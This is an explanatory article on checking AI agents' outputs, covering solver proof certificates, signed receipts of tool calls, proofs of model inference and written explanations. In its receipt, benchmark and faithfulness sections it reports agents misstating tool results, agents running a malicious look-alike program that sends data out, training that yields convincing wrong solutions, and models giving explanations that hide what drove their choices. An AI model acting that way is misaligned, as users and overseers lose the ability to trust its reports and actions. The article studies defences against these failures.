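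RAT steps are not safe in SMT proofs. Suppose the only constraint is x < 0. No clause contains ¬(x > 0), so the RAT rule would allow the clause x > 0. Combined with the theory lemma above, this yields the empty clause and so refutes a satisfiable formula. Setting a variable to true is harmless only if the theory doesn't link it to other variables. Philipp's format therefore excludes RAT steps and allows new symbols only through definitions and named examples like j.

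SMT solvers also simplify a formula before searching, and a proof that starts from the simplified version leaves the simplification unchecked. Sundance writes its proofs in eDRAT, which extends DRAT with theory lemmas but can't express simplification, so Shah and colleagues simplify very little. Even so, Philipp found that Sundance could write a proof for the wrong problem. In one script, the user asserts x = 1, withdraws it, and then asserts x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original script and rejects any assumption not in force there, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

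Solvers differ in how much of this evidence they write. Sundance just records each theory lemma with a label, and its checker can pass the lemmas to other SMT solvers. This makes proofs easy to produce, and in tests on more than 21,000 queries, all but one of Sundance's proofs passed, and that one's check timed out. But a user who checks lemmas this way still has to trust an SMT solver, though only on many small questions. In Air Force Research Laboratory's *Certified Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT) Solving for System Verification* (2017), the solver CVC4 writes detailed proofs of its lemmas, but only after it has found a contradiction and only for the lemmas it used. Philipp's extended Z3 marks any step it can't justify as a hole. A hole always fails the check, but the failure matters only if the empty clause depends on that hole.

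### Proofs that nothing better exists

Clauses are poorly suited to counting. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) cites a classical result that proofs of this principle are exponentially long if they use resolution, the kind of reasoning behind RUP steps. Proofs that can add inequalities need only polynomial length.

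VeriPB is a proof format based on such inequalities. It counts "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, so x ∨ y becomes x + y ≥ 1, and ¬x stands for 1 − x. A proof may use four main operations, known as cutting-planes reasoning:

- add two inequalities
- multiply one by a positive whole number
- divide one by a positive whole number, rounding every coefficient and the right side up
- lower any coefficient that exceeds the right side to the value of the right side

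Division and lowering apply once all coefficients are non-negative. Step 5 of the two-feature proof uses addition, then division. Since y + ¬y = 1, adding x + y ≥ 1 and x + ¬y ≥ 1 gives 2x + 1 ≥ 2, which simplifies to 2x ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x ≥ 1.

*Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) describes a further VeriPB rule for optimization. Once a proof contains a valid solution, it may add a constraint requiring a strictly better one. If the proof then derives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, no better solution exists, so the one already found is optimal.

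Suppose a product has four features a, b, c and d, any two of which clash, and the user wants as few as possible switched off. The solver proposes a alone, which leaves three off. The checker confirms that this breaks no rule, and the proof may now demand at most two off, which is the same as a + b + c + d ≥ 2. The refutation goes as follows:

1. The clashes among a, b and c are ¬a + ¬b ≥ 1, ¬a + ¬c ≥ 1 and ¬b + ¬c ≥ 1. Their sum is 2¬a + 2¬b + 2¬c ≥ 3.
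2. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives ¬a + ¬b + ¬c ≥ 2, so at least two of these three are off. The same holds for the other three trios.
3. Each feature belongs to three trios, so adding all four inequalities gives 3¬a + 3¬b + 3¬c + 3¬d ≥ 8.
4. Dividing by 3 and rounding up gives ¬a + ¬b + ¬c + ¬d ≥ 3.
5. Adding the demand a + b + c + d ≥ 2 gives 4 ≥ 5, which is 0 ≥ 1.

The rounding is essential because setting every feature to half on would satisfy all the clash constraints and the demand, so multipliers like those for the workshop could not refute the demand. A proof of this kind could replace the flag "optimal: True" for the tour of Austria's capitals. It would contain the tour, the demand for a shorter one and a derivation of 0 ≥ 1 from that demand and the rules for a tour.

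### Expressive formats and simple checkers

A proof format has to be expressive enough that a solver can log sophisticated reasoning in few steps and without slowing down much. It also has to be simple enough that a correct checker is easy to write. Bjørner and colleagues write that this conflict "goes to the heart of proof logging". Constraint programming shows how it can go wrong.

In constraint programming, variables can take many values, and a single constraint may require every variable in a group to have a different value. Some solvers wrote out a reason, called an explanation, for each conclusion, but users had to trust that the reasons were correct. Bjørner and colleagues report that this approach proved unsatisfactory because explanations are too expressive for simple programs to check efficiently.

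If A and B can each be 1 or 2, C can be 1, 2 or 3, and all three must differ, a solver can conclude that C is 3 because A and B use up 1 and 2. This reasoning is sound, but to accept it, a checker must be able to handle this kind of argument about differing values, and constraint solvers use many other kinds. In VeriPB, the argument becomes a sum of inequalities, where A₁ means "A is 1", and so on. A and B each have a value, so A₁ + A₂ ≥ 1 and B₁ + B₂ ≥ 1. At most one variable is 1, so ¬A₁ + ¬B₁ + ¬C₁ ≥ 2, and the same goes for 2. The checker only has to add these four inequalities and cancel terms to get ¬C₁ + ¬C₂ ≥ 2, which means C is neither 1 nor 2. An agent's explanation in words resembles the solver's original, unchecked reason. It may well be correct and useful to a person, but a simple program cannot confirm it.

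Simple proof formats leave more work for the people who build solvers. Vandesande and colleagues give the example of two constraints whose variables are each 0 or 1, 12x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ ≥ 6 and 12x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ ≥ 9. They are equivalent because the sum can be 0, 4, 5, 9, 12 or more, but never 6, 7 or 8. A solver may detect this and treat them as one constraint. Establishing such equivalences from scratch is NP-hard in general, so Vandesande and colleagues had to devise a way for their solver to log a derivation of each one for the checker. Adding proof logging can take less effort than this. Ciaran McCreesh told the seminar that a master's student had added it to a solver that finds the largest group of mutually connected vertices in a graph.

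SMT developers have mostly chosen expressive formats. The solver cvc5 has a proof calculus with more than 660 rules, and Bjørner and colleagues warn that for such systems it can be hard to tell even whether the rules are consistent. Philipp's formal specification for SMT certificates takes 489 lines, compared with 26 for the simpler LRAT format. A person has to review every line, since no program can tell whether a specification matches what its author intended.

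The seminar also discussed whether undergraduate courses should teach that every algorithm ought to be certifying. Most participants thought this too extreme, but also thought that nobody should ignore the question. These participants, who build such systems, took a milder position than McConnell and colleagues.

### From a certificate to a theorem

A checker normally prints a word such as "verified", which other proofs cannot build on. If a proof assistant such as Lean does the checking, the result is a named theorem that other proofs can use.

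One way to let a small checker verify a solver's certificate is to translate each step into a step of a Lean proof. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) does this for the solver cvc5. It supports about 200 of cvc5's proof rules and leaves any step it can't translate for the user to prove. Lean's small kernel then checks the whole proof. The drawback is that the Lean proof grows with the certificate, and for large certificates it no longer fits in memory.

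The alternative is reflection, in which the developer writes the checker as a function in Lean and proves once that, for every formula F and certificate π, if check(F, π) returns true, then F is unsatisfiable. To import a certificate, Lean runs the function as compiled code and applies this general theorem to the result. The proof stays short however long the certificate is. But the kernel accepts the result as an axiom instead of repeating the run, so anyone who relies on the resulting theorem also relies on Lean's compiler.

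Szeider uses reflection in both of his 2026 tools. His LRAT importer, lrat-catcher, can check a certificate while the solver is still writing it. The solver sends its output through a pipe, and the importer reads it in blocks, keeping only the clauses still in force. Each block that passes shows that if the clauses left after it are contradictory, the clauses before it were too. Together, the blocks show that if the clauses left at the end are contradictory, so is the original formula.

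Nobody can reread a stream afterwards, so Szeider proved that the check is sound for every possible stream. Corrupted or malicious data can make the import fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The only extra code to trust is the 171 lines that read the pipe. Szeider imported 174 terabytes of certificates for a single geometry problem without storing any of them. Because no certificate is left to pass on, a sceptic who wants to repeat the check has to run the solver again. The importer can also work from a stored certificate, in which case it keeps a copy of the steps that others can recheck.

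PBLean does the same for VeriPB proofs. VeriPB's software first rewrites a proof into a basic version with only eight types of rule, filling in details much as a converter adds hints to a DRAT proof. PBLean then checks the basic version by reflection. It also has a replay mode that doesn't require trusting the compiler but is practical only for small proofs.

PBLean can also prove results about the problem that a formula encodes. The four clashing features are an instance of the independent-set problem, which asks for a group of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Szeider wrote the translation from a graph to inequalities in Lean and proved that if the inequalities have no solution, the graph has no independent set of the requested size. The final theorem is therefore about the graph itself, and a mistake in the translation would have made the proof fail. This requires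 someone to state the question in Lean first, which users who ask an agent in English have not done.

### Which solvers write proofs today

The SAT community has gone furthest. Vandesande and colleagues note that the main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required proofs for several years. Elsewhere the picture is mixed:

| Solver | Kind of problem | Proofs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
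| CaDiCaL | SAT | yes, in LRAT | Szeider |
| RoundingSat, Sat4j | inequalities over on/off variables, with optimization | yes, in VeriPB | Bjørner and colleagues |
| Sundance | SMT for program verification | yes, for every "unsatisfiable", but it supports few theories | Shah and colleagues |
| cvc5 | SMT | yes, for all mainstream features | Bjørner and colleagues |
| SCIP 10 | integer programming | in part: most techniques of its exact mode | Bjørner and colleagues |
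| Z3 | SMT | in part: coarse steps, some theories missing | Shah and colleagues |
| clingo | answer-set programming, a rule-based language for search problems | only in a version modified by Philipp's agents | Philipp |
| Alt-Ergo | SMT | no | Shah and colleagues |

MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT, has recently caught up. Researchers have now shown how to log proofs for all its main search methods, through work by Vandesande and colleagues and a companion paper. In hardware verification, one track of the 2024 model-checking competition required certificates from every entrant. Provers for first-order logic, the language that LINC translates into, lag well behind SAT solvers in producing checkable proofs. Erika Ábrahám told the 2025 seminar that a solution for nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers still seemed completely out of reach.

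For commercial integer-programming solvers in particular, the obstacle to proof logging is partly a lack of demand. Ambros Gleixner, who works on proof logging for SCIP, said at the seminar that customers want a good solution fast and are unaware of any problem with wrong answers. Vendors therefore gain nothing by adding proofs, and they may worry that a proof log would reveal how their solver works. Gleixner expects more interest where correctness matters to outsiders, as in kidney exchanges or auctions with legal fairness requirements.

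Even where proofs are available, few people check them. Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers don't check their solvers' proofs, partly because producing proofs slows the solver and can require turning off optimizations. Agent developers have another problem because many use Z3, whose proofs have gaps. To get certificates now, they can encode the problem for a SAT solver or one that logs VeriPB proofs if every variable is on/off or has only a few possible values, and use cvc5 if the problem needs arithmetic or other theories.

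## The case for signed records of tool calls

Solvers can prove their verdicts because the question is a formula, but most tools that agents use answer other kinds of questions. No small program can prove that a mailbox contains three messages from Alice, or that a web page mentions a product recall. The mail server's reply is the best evidence about the mailbox, and users would accept it if they could see it. But they can't tell whether the agent contacted the server at all, or whether its answer matches the reply.

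The case for receipts is that users most need to settle these doubts, and a signed record can settle them with little overhead for almost any tool. Receipts also cover actions. When an agent writes "I have sent the invoice", the question is whether it did so, and there is no answer to certify.

Basu illustrates the problem with an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. A user who believes this assumes that the agent called the mail tool, the tool returned three results, and the emails are about the deadline. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. A receipt gives direct evidence about the first two.

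### The fields of a receipt

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the software that runs the tools is called the runtime. It writes a receipt for each call the model requests, then gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. For a mailbox search, the receipt contains these fields:

| Field | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a unique code | lets a claim in the reply refer to this call |
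| Tool name | email_search | shows which tool ran |
| Input hash | a fingerprint of the search terms | fixes what the agent asked |
| Output hash | a fingerprint of the raw result | fixes what the tool returned |
| Result count | 3 | allows a quick check of numbers |
| Extracted facts | sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | allows a quick check of details |
| Time and duration | date and time, 150 milliseconds | places the call in the session |
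| Signature | a code that depends on a secret key | shows that the runtime wrote the receipt |

Any change to the data changes the hash, so someone who has the search result can confirm that it is the one on record. The hash alone does not reveal the result.

The runtime computes the signature from the secret key, the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Without the key, the model cannot write a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Basu writes that changing the result count would also invalidate the signature, but the formula in the paper leaves out the count and the extracted facts. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. A careful checker would recount the results in the raw output, whose hash is covered by the signature.

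NabaOS uses the same key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable for a personal agent whose owner runs the software. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) signs with a secret key and checks with a public one, so outsiders can check receipts without being able to forge them. Its signing program runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools, and records whether each call ran and whether it succeeded. If a tool rejects the request, returns an error or crashes, the receipt cannot support a claim that the agent finished the job. The program can convert its receipts to and from AER-1, a draft standard for records of tool calls.

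### Three emails reported as five

Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three and stores a receipt with a count of 3. The model replies, "Alice sent you 5 emails." As its instructions require, it adds a tag that marks the sentence as direct tool output and cites the receipt. Ordinary code then checks the reply:

1. It looks up the identifier and finds the receipt.
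2. It recomputes the signature with the secret key and gets a match, so the receipt is genuine.
3. It compares the 5 in the reply with the 3 in the receipt and flags the claim.

Depending on its settings, the runtime then warns the user or blocks the reply. Other errors show up at different steps. If the model invents a search, no receipt matches the identifier, and if it writes that Alice sent nothing, the claim conflicts with the count of 3.

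"Alice seems worried about the deadline" may be a fair reading of the emails, but the tool didn't return that statement. NabaOS therefore labels it an inference and checks only that there are emails from Alice to infer it from. The labels show the user which statements come from the tool and which are the model's interpretation. Basu takes this approach from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies knowledge by its source, such as perception, inference or testimony.

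All of these checks compare the reply with the search that the agent ran. If the agent had searched only last week's mail and found three messages, "Alice sent you 3 emails" would pass every check, even if the mailbox held forty more from her. Somebody would have to read the search terms to notice the error.

### How well the checks work

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 agent replies in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an error of one of six kinds, with 200 of each:

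| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| a wrong fact, such as the sender's name | 89.1% |
| a wrong count | 87.6% |
| an inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| a citation of a page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds per reply and wrongly flagged 4 percent of correct replies. The best alternative, a classifier that looks for statistical signs of made-up text, caught 68 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of correct replies. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45 percent of the errors and took several seconds.

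Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the rates for the six kinds of error average only 87 percent with equal numbers of each. The system also missed some invented calls, which is surprising because looking up an identifier either succeeds or fails. The weak point is probably the step before the comparison, in which software has to find the claim in a sentence. Basu reports this problem in Chinese, where the software sometimes misread counts because the language groups large numbers by ten thousands.

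Two features of the study limit how far its rates apply to real agents. First, Basu made the errors by editing correct replies, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". The rates therefore measure how well NabaOS finds planted errors, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. They don't measure how often agents misreport their tools. Second, the model has to supply the tags. Claude models did so about 92 percent of the time and open-weight models about 85 percent, and NabaOS treats an untagged reply as having no evidence. A dishonest model could tag every guess as tool output, but it would still fail the checks for invented calls and wrong counts, which work without tags.

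Maxwell's results suggest that unedited replies are harder to check. Maxwell's software looks for sentences in which the model claims to have completed an action, then searches for a receipt of a matching successful call. Maxwell tried it on 60 replies that two open-weight models wrote after real tool calls, some of which Maxwell had made fail. It caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Seven of those false alarms were honest reports of failed attempts. The other six involved tools whose names the software did not recognise, such as git_commit. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads only to a retry, while a missed unsupported claim could corrupt later work. Still, matching free text to the signed record seems harder than signing it.

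### Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a given output from a given prompt. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights. Basu argues that such proofs are a poor fit for interactive agents because they take too much computation and prove the wrong thing.

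Basu wrote in March 2026 that proofs take minutes of computation per query, and measurements from that time agree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.74 seconds to prove a run of a coding assistant and 0.28 seconds to verify the proof.

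Newer systems handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and are not zero-knowledge. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token. Solberg puts its speed at about 111 tokens per second, or about nine seconds for a 1,024-token window. However, it reaches that speed only in batches of 24 windows, and by default each proof checks a single output token. Its overhead is 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

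Sable and FlashProve also require the provider to serve a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the provider's software unchanged, but a proof took 450.2 seconds of processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Proofs no longer take minutes per query in every system, but they still take far longer than checking a receipt.

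Basu's other objection, which applies at any speed, is that a model can make things up even when every step of its computation runs correctly. In the email example, a valid proof would confirm that this model wrote "5" when given three emails. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) describes a similar gap in proofs about private medical data, where an agent that picks the wrong statistical test still gets a valid proof for it.

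Proofs of inference address a different worry. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users cannot tell whether a reply came unaltered from the model they were promised. A routing service could have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker could have changed the text. Basu thinks users of a personal assistant seldom worry about this, but accepts that the two methods can work together.

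Basu's comparison is less fair to zkAgent, whose proof covers tool results as well as the model. For each result, the proof includes evidence that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or that a particular program computed it. Wang and colleagues want to catch a provider that invents tool results. Basu's receipts cannot do that, because such a provider would hold the signing key. The argument for receipts over proofs is therefore strong when users run the agent themselves, but much weaker when they distrust the company hosting it.

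### Valid receipts attached to the wrong claim

Suppose the agent searches for emails from Alice and gets three, then searches for emails from Bob and gets five. It writes "Alice sent you 5 emails" and cites the receipt for Bob. The receipt is genuine and its count is 5, so a checker that compares only the numbers would accept the claim. NabaOS might catch this mistake because it also compares names. In general, though, a log can show that the calls happened and a citation can point to a real passage without establishing that the cited evidence supports the claim.

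Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie the pieces together. For each claim, their software records:

- where the claim stands in the agent's answer, so that a checker can cut out those characters and confirm that they match
- the exact passage that supports it, with its document, position, wording and hash
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to and including the answer
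- which run this was, which version of each source the agent saw and whether it had permission to see it

A final hash then covers all of these. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end, it is

D = H(label ‖ events ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ run and versions)

The label is a fixed text that marks the format. Moving the claim to another passage, run or version of a document changes one of the inputs, so D no longer matches. In the email example, the record would fix Bob's search results as the evidence for the sentence about Alice. If the agent later swapped in other evidence, a reader could see the mismatch.

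To test this, Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions in valid records, such as replacing the claim or swapping in evidence from another document. The checker detected 1,275 of them. When they attached an existing citation and log to a different claim, a system that stored citations and logs separately detected the change only 18 percent of the time. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23 percent, and the full method reached 99 percent. Creating and checking a record took about two milliseconds in total.

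A valid record may still cite a passage that does not support the claim. Two people independently judged 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled their disagreements. A rule that accepted every claim with a valid record let through 93.75 percent of the unsupported ones. Requiring the passage to contain at least half of the claim's words reduced this to 32 percent. Also requiring numbers, names and dates to match, and rejecting listed opposites such as "before" and "after", reduced it to 7 percent. The stricter rule also rejected slightly more of the supported claims. These rules are useful filters, but they only estimate whether a passage supports a claim, while checking the hashes shows exactly whether the record has changed.

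Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run can be trusted. Their final hash uses no secret key, so someone who could rewrite the entire record could also compute a new hash for it. One remedy they suggest is a signed log that nobody can alter afterwards, which would combine their method with receipts like Maxwell's.

### Genuine records of false results and harmful calls

A receipt can be genuine even when the result it records is false, as with a buggy solver's wrong verdict. Maxwell notes that a faulty or malicious server can report success when it did nothing. In Basu's test, 1.3 percent of the claims with the highest trust rating were wrong, mostly because the tool's output contained an error. Receipts also cover only the calls that pass through the signing software. If an agent can reach the outside world another way, such as through a command line, its actions there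 leave no receipt.

A tool can also return the right output while doing something forbidden. For example, OpenAI released a program that removes personal information from documents, and someone published a copy that also loaded software for stealing data. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this danger. Each test gives the agent an ordinary request, such as redacting a document or transcribing speech, and three similarly named programs that can do it. Two are harmless, but the third, a "functional counterfeit", produces identical output and also sends data out, writes outside its folder or reads an unrelated file. The agent can read all the code before it chooses, and every program runs in a sealed environment that logs its actions.

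In the first experiment, the agent completed all 180 tasks correctly. It ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials that listed it first and in none of the 120 that listed it second or third. In all 27 failures, the agent looked at only one program. The harmful code was visible in the file it had read, but it ran the program anyway. Across 20 models and 1,500 trials, agents ran the counterfeit 167 times and returned the correct output each time.

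Seven of the 20 models never ran the counterfeit in those trials. Xu and colleagues then offered these seven only one program. When that program was the counterfeit, the models ran it in 55 of 175 trials, so their earlier avoidance of it had depended partly on having a safe alternative.

Telling agents to compare all three programs cut failures from 27 in 60 trials to none when the counterfeit came first in the list. The instruction helped less when the harmful code could also be in files that the program imported, where failures fell from 34 to 9 in 216 trials. On two new kinds of task it made almost no difference, with 26 failures in 60 trials without the instruction and 25 in 60 with it. Xu and colleagues ran 7,549 trials in total, and none of the instructions they tried removed the problem everywhere.

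No check of the output alone can reliably tell a safe run from a harmful one. Suppose a safe run and a harmful run have the same request, input and output. A judge who sees only those three things, for one of the two runs chosen at random, can do no better than guess which run it is. Checking a certificate has the same limitation, since a solver could return a valid proof and also send the user's formula to a stranger.

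NabaOS receipts would differ only in the tool's name and the timing, because their hashes cover the input and output. Xu and colleagues recommend linking each output to the code the agent inspected and ran, and to a log of what that code did. Adding a hash of the code to the receipt would show which of the three programs ran, but someone would still have to find out which was the counterfeit.

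## The case for explanations in words

A user who learns that no setting of the two features works will usually want to change something, but neither a receipt nor a certificate helps them decide what. The two-line LRAT proof shows that the four clauses cannot all be true, but a user who trusts it still doesn't know why the rules clash or which one to relax. A sentence can explain the clash and help the user choose: "x and y each need the other, yet they may not both be on, and you want at least one." The user may then remember that "never both" dates from an older version of the product, and drop it.

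A written explanation can also reveal a mistake that no proof check would catch, such as a rule the agent added on its own.

### Which rules clash and which to drop

Software can compute the content of this kind of explanation, so the agent doesn't have to make it up. A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or minimal core, is a set of rules that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were left out. A minimal correction set is a set of rules whose removal lets all the others hold together, with no rule removed unnecessarily.

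For the two features, the only minimal core is the full set of four rules. Each rule is also a correction set by itself:

- Without "at least one is on", both can be off.
- Without "y needs x", y can be on alone.
- Without "x needs y", x can be on alone.
- Without "never both", both can be on.

Now suppose the user adds a feature z, with rule 5, "z must be on", and rule 6, "x and z are never on together". Rules 1 and 2 force x on, so rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 form another core. Dropping "never both" is no longer enough, because x still clashes with z. The user can drop rule 1 or rule 2, which belong to both cores. Otherwise they must drop two rules, either 3 or 4, and either 5 or 6. In general, the minimal correction sets are exactly the selections that include a rule from every minimal core and contain no superfluous rule. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended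 algorithms and examples)* (2023) builds its algorithms on this relationship.

A simple way to find a core is to remove each rule in turn and put it back only if the remaining rules become satisfiable. Applied to the six rules in order, this method puts back rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 and leaves out 3 and 4. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses it to help language models repair their formulas. The model sees the rules in the core, which are much more useful to an agent than the bare word "unsatisfiable", and must decide whether it mistranslated one of them or the problem has no solution.

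A program can check these results too. To check a core, it needs a proof that the rules conflict and, for each rule, a setting that satisfies all the others. To check a correction set, it needs one working setting to show that the change is sufficient, and further proofs to show that no part of the change would have been enough on its own.

### What users gained from conflicts in words

Large problems can have far more conflicts than anyone wants to read. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The system used the conflicts to answer questions such as "Why is the task unsolvable?" and the corrections to answer "How can I make the task solvable?" One group chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. The other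 group could write freely to a language model, which chose which of the computed conflicts and corrections to present and put them into words.

The language-model group averaged 20.8 out of 27 and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference, but the language-model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. An earlier study found that explaining conflicts worked better than giving no explanation, so explanations may improve people's plans mostly through their computed content rather than their fluent wording. However, Fouilhé and colleagues used only one planning problem and did not measure whether the language model's summaries were correct.

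Users also need to choose among corrections, because the software doesn't know which goals matter most to them. The tool in *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) proposes a set of corrections, lets the user accept part of it, and computes a new set.

### From solver proofs to steps people can follow

A core shows which rules clash but not how. For the two features, the LRAT proof shows how, and an agent could translate it almost line by line: "Suppose x is off. You want at least one feature, so y is on, but y needs x. So x must be on. Then y must be on too, and you ruled out having both."

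Longer proofs don't translate this well. A solver's intermediate results can be long "or" statements, and they may contain variables that the software introduced and the user has never seen. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, rewrite the proof so that each step derives simple facts from the user's own rules and earlier facts:

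1. Remove steps about the software's own variables, and pass their reasons on to the later steps that used them.
2. Replace the solver's constraints with the user's rules from which they came.
3. Delete steps that nothing later depends on.
4. Keep only conclusions about a single variable, again passing on the reasons for the rest.
5. If time allows, reduce the reasons for each step to a minimal set.

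On 100 unsolvable Sudokus, the version without the final reduction was about 100 times faster than an earlier method that builds explanations from scratch. But its explanations averaged 86 steps, and the hardest step used 7.5 rules on average, compared with 37 steps and 1.2 rules for the earlier method. The most thorough final reduction lowered these averages to 63 steps and 3.4 rules. These counts are only a rough guide to how easy an explanation is to follow. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) instead learn what people prefer by asking them to compare pairs of steps. In tests with simulated and real users, their method consistently produced better explanations than the standard approach.

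*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) combines solver proofs with a language model. In Hitori, the player shades cells in a grid of numbers so that no number appears twice unshaded in a row or column, no two shaded cells share an edge, and the unshaded cells form one connected region. For one 5-by-5 puzzle, the solver's proof that the solution is unique was 82,438 characters long.

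Pacheco and colleagues break such a proof into one small proof per cell, a method they call proof staging. Their tool first handles cells it can settle using the rules about repeated numbers and neighbouring shaded cells, preferring those with short proofs. Later proofs can use each settled cell as a fact. Each proof starts by assuming the opposite of what it should show about its cell, just as the LRAT proof assumed x was off. If a cell depends on the connection rule, the tool draws a picture of how the grid would break apart. For a 25-by-25 puzzle, staging replaced a proof of 4.09 million characters with seven pictures and 618 short proofs totalling 63,121 characters.

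The language model DeepSeek R1 then put individual proofs into words, and two expert annotators rated 275 of these explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations of harder steps from late in the puzzles averaged 4.4 to 4.5 for correctness, while those of easy early steps averaged only 3.0 to 3.3, partly because the model described the steps imprecisely. One sample explanation in the paper says that a cell "must remain unshaded" and in the next line counts the same cell as shaded. The solver's proof of that step is sound and the conclusion is right, but a reader who follows the words closely will get stuck. Pacheco and colleagues had not yet tested whether the explanations help people solve puzzles.

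### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Many questions have no solver proof to translate, so the model has to write the whole argument itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They call this quality legibility. Training alternated between two phases:

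- The small model, called the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The large model, called the prover, practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

Training the next verifier on the sneaky solutions made it harder to fool. To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. After the prover trained with the verifier, its helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct.

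Training for legibility reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for training on correctness alone. The method also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. The contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

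Kim and Lee split the job between a solver model, which only has to find the answer, and a translator model, which rewrites the solution in a checkable form. The pair got 56.9 percent of problems right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 percent, while a single model trained similarly to the 2024 prover got 22.3 percent. Splitting the job nearly removes the loss of accuracy that comes with making solutions checkable, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. They also count a translation as faithful if it keeps the same final answer, so its argument may differ completely from the solver's.

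Models without legibility training vary widely in how much their reasoning helps weaker models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, those from more accurate models tended to help slightly less. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third for accuracy, ranked first for helpfulness, so strong models can write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

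### When the explanation is not what produced the answer

The main objection to prose is that a clear explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options cut accuracy by up to 36 percent. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the order and justified whichever option they had chosen. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes continue to "reason" long after settling on an answer. It also cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem.

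In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations are informative but unreliable. They asked 18 models to make decisions and explain them, then had other models predict what each would decide in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation reduced wrong predictions by 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

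In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

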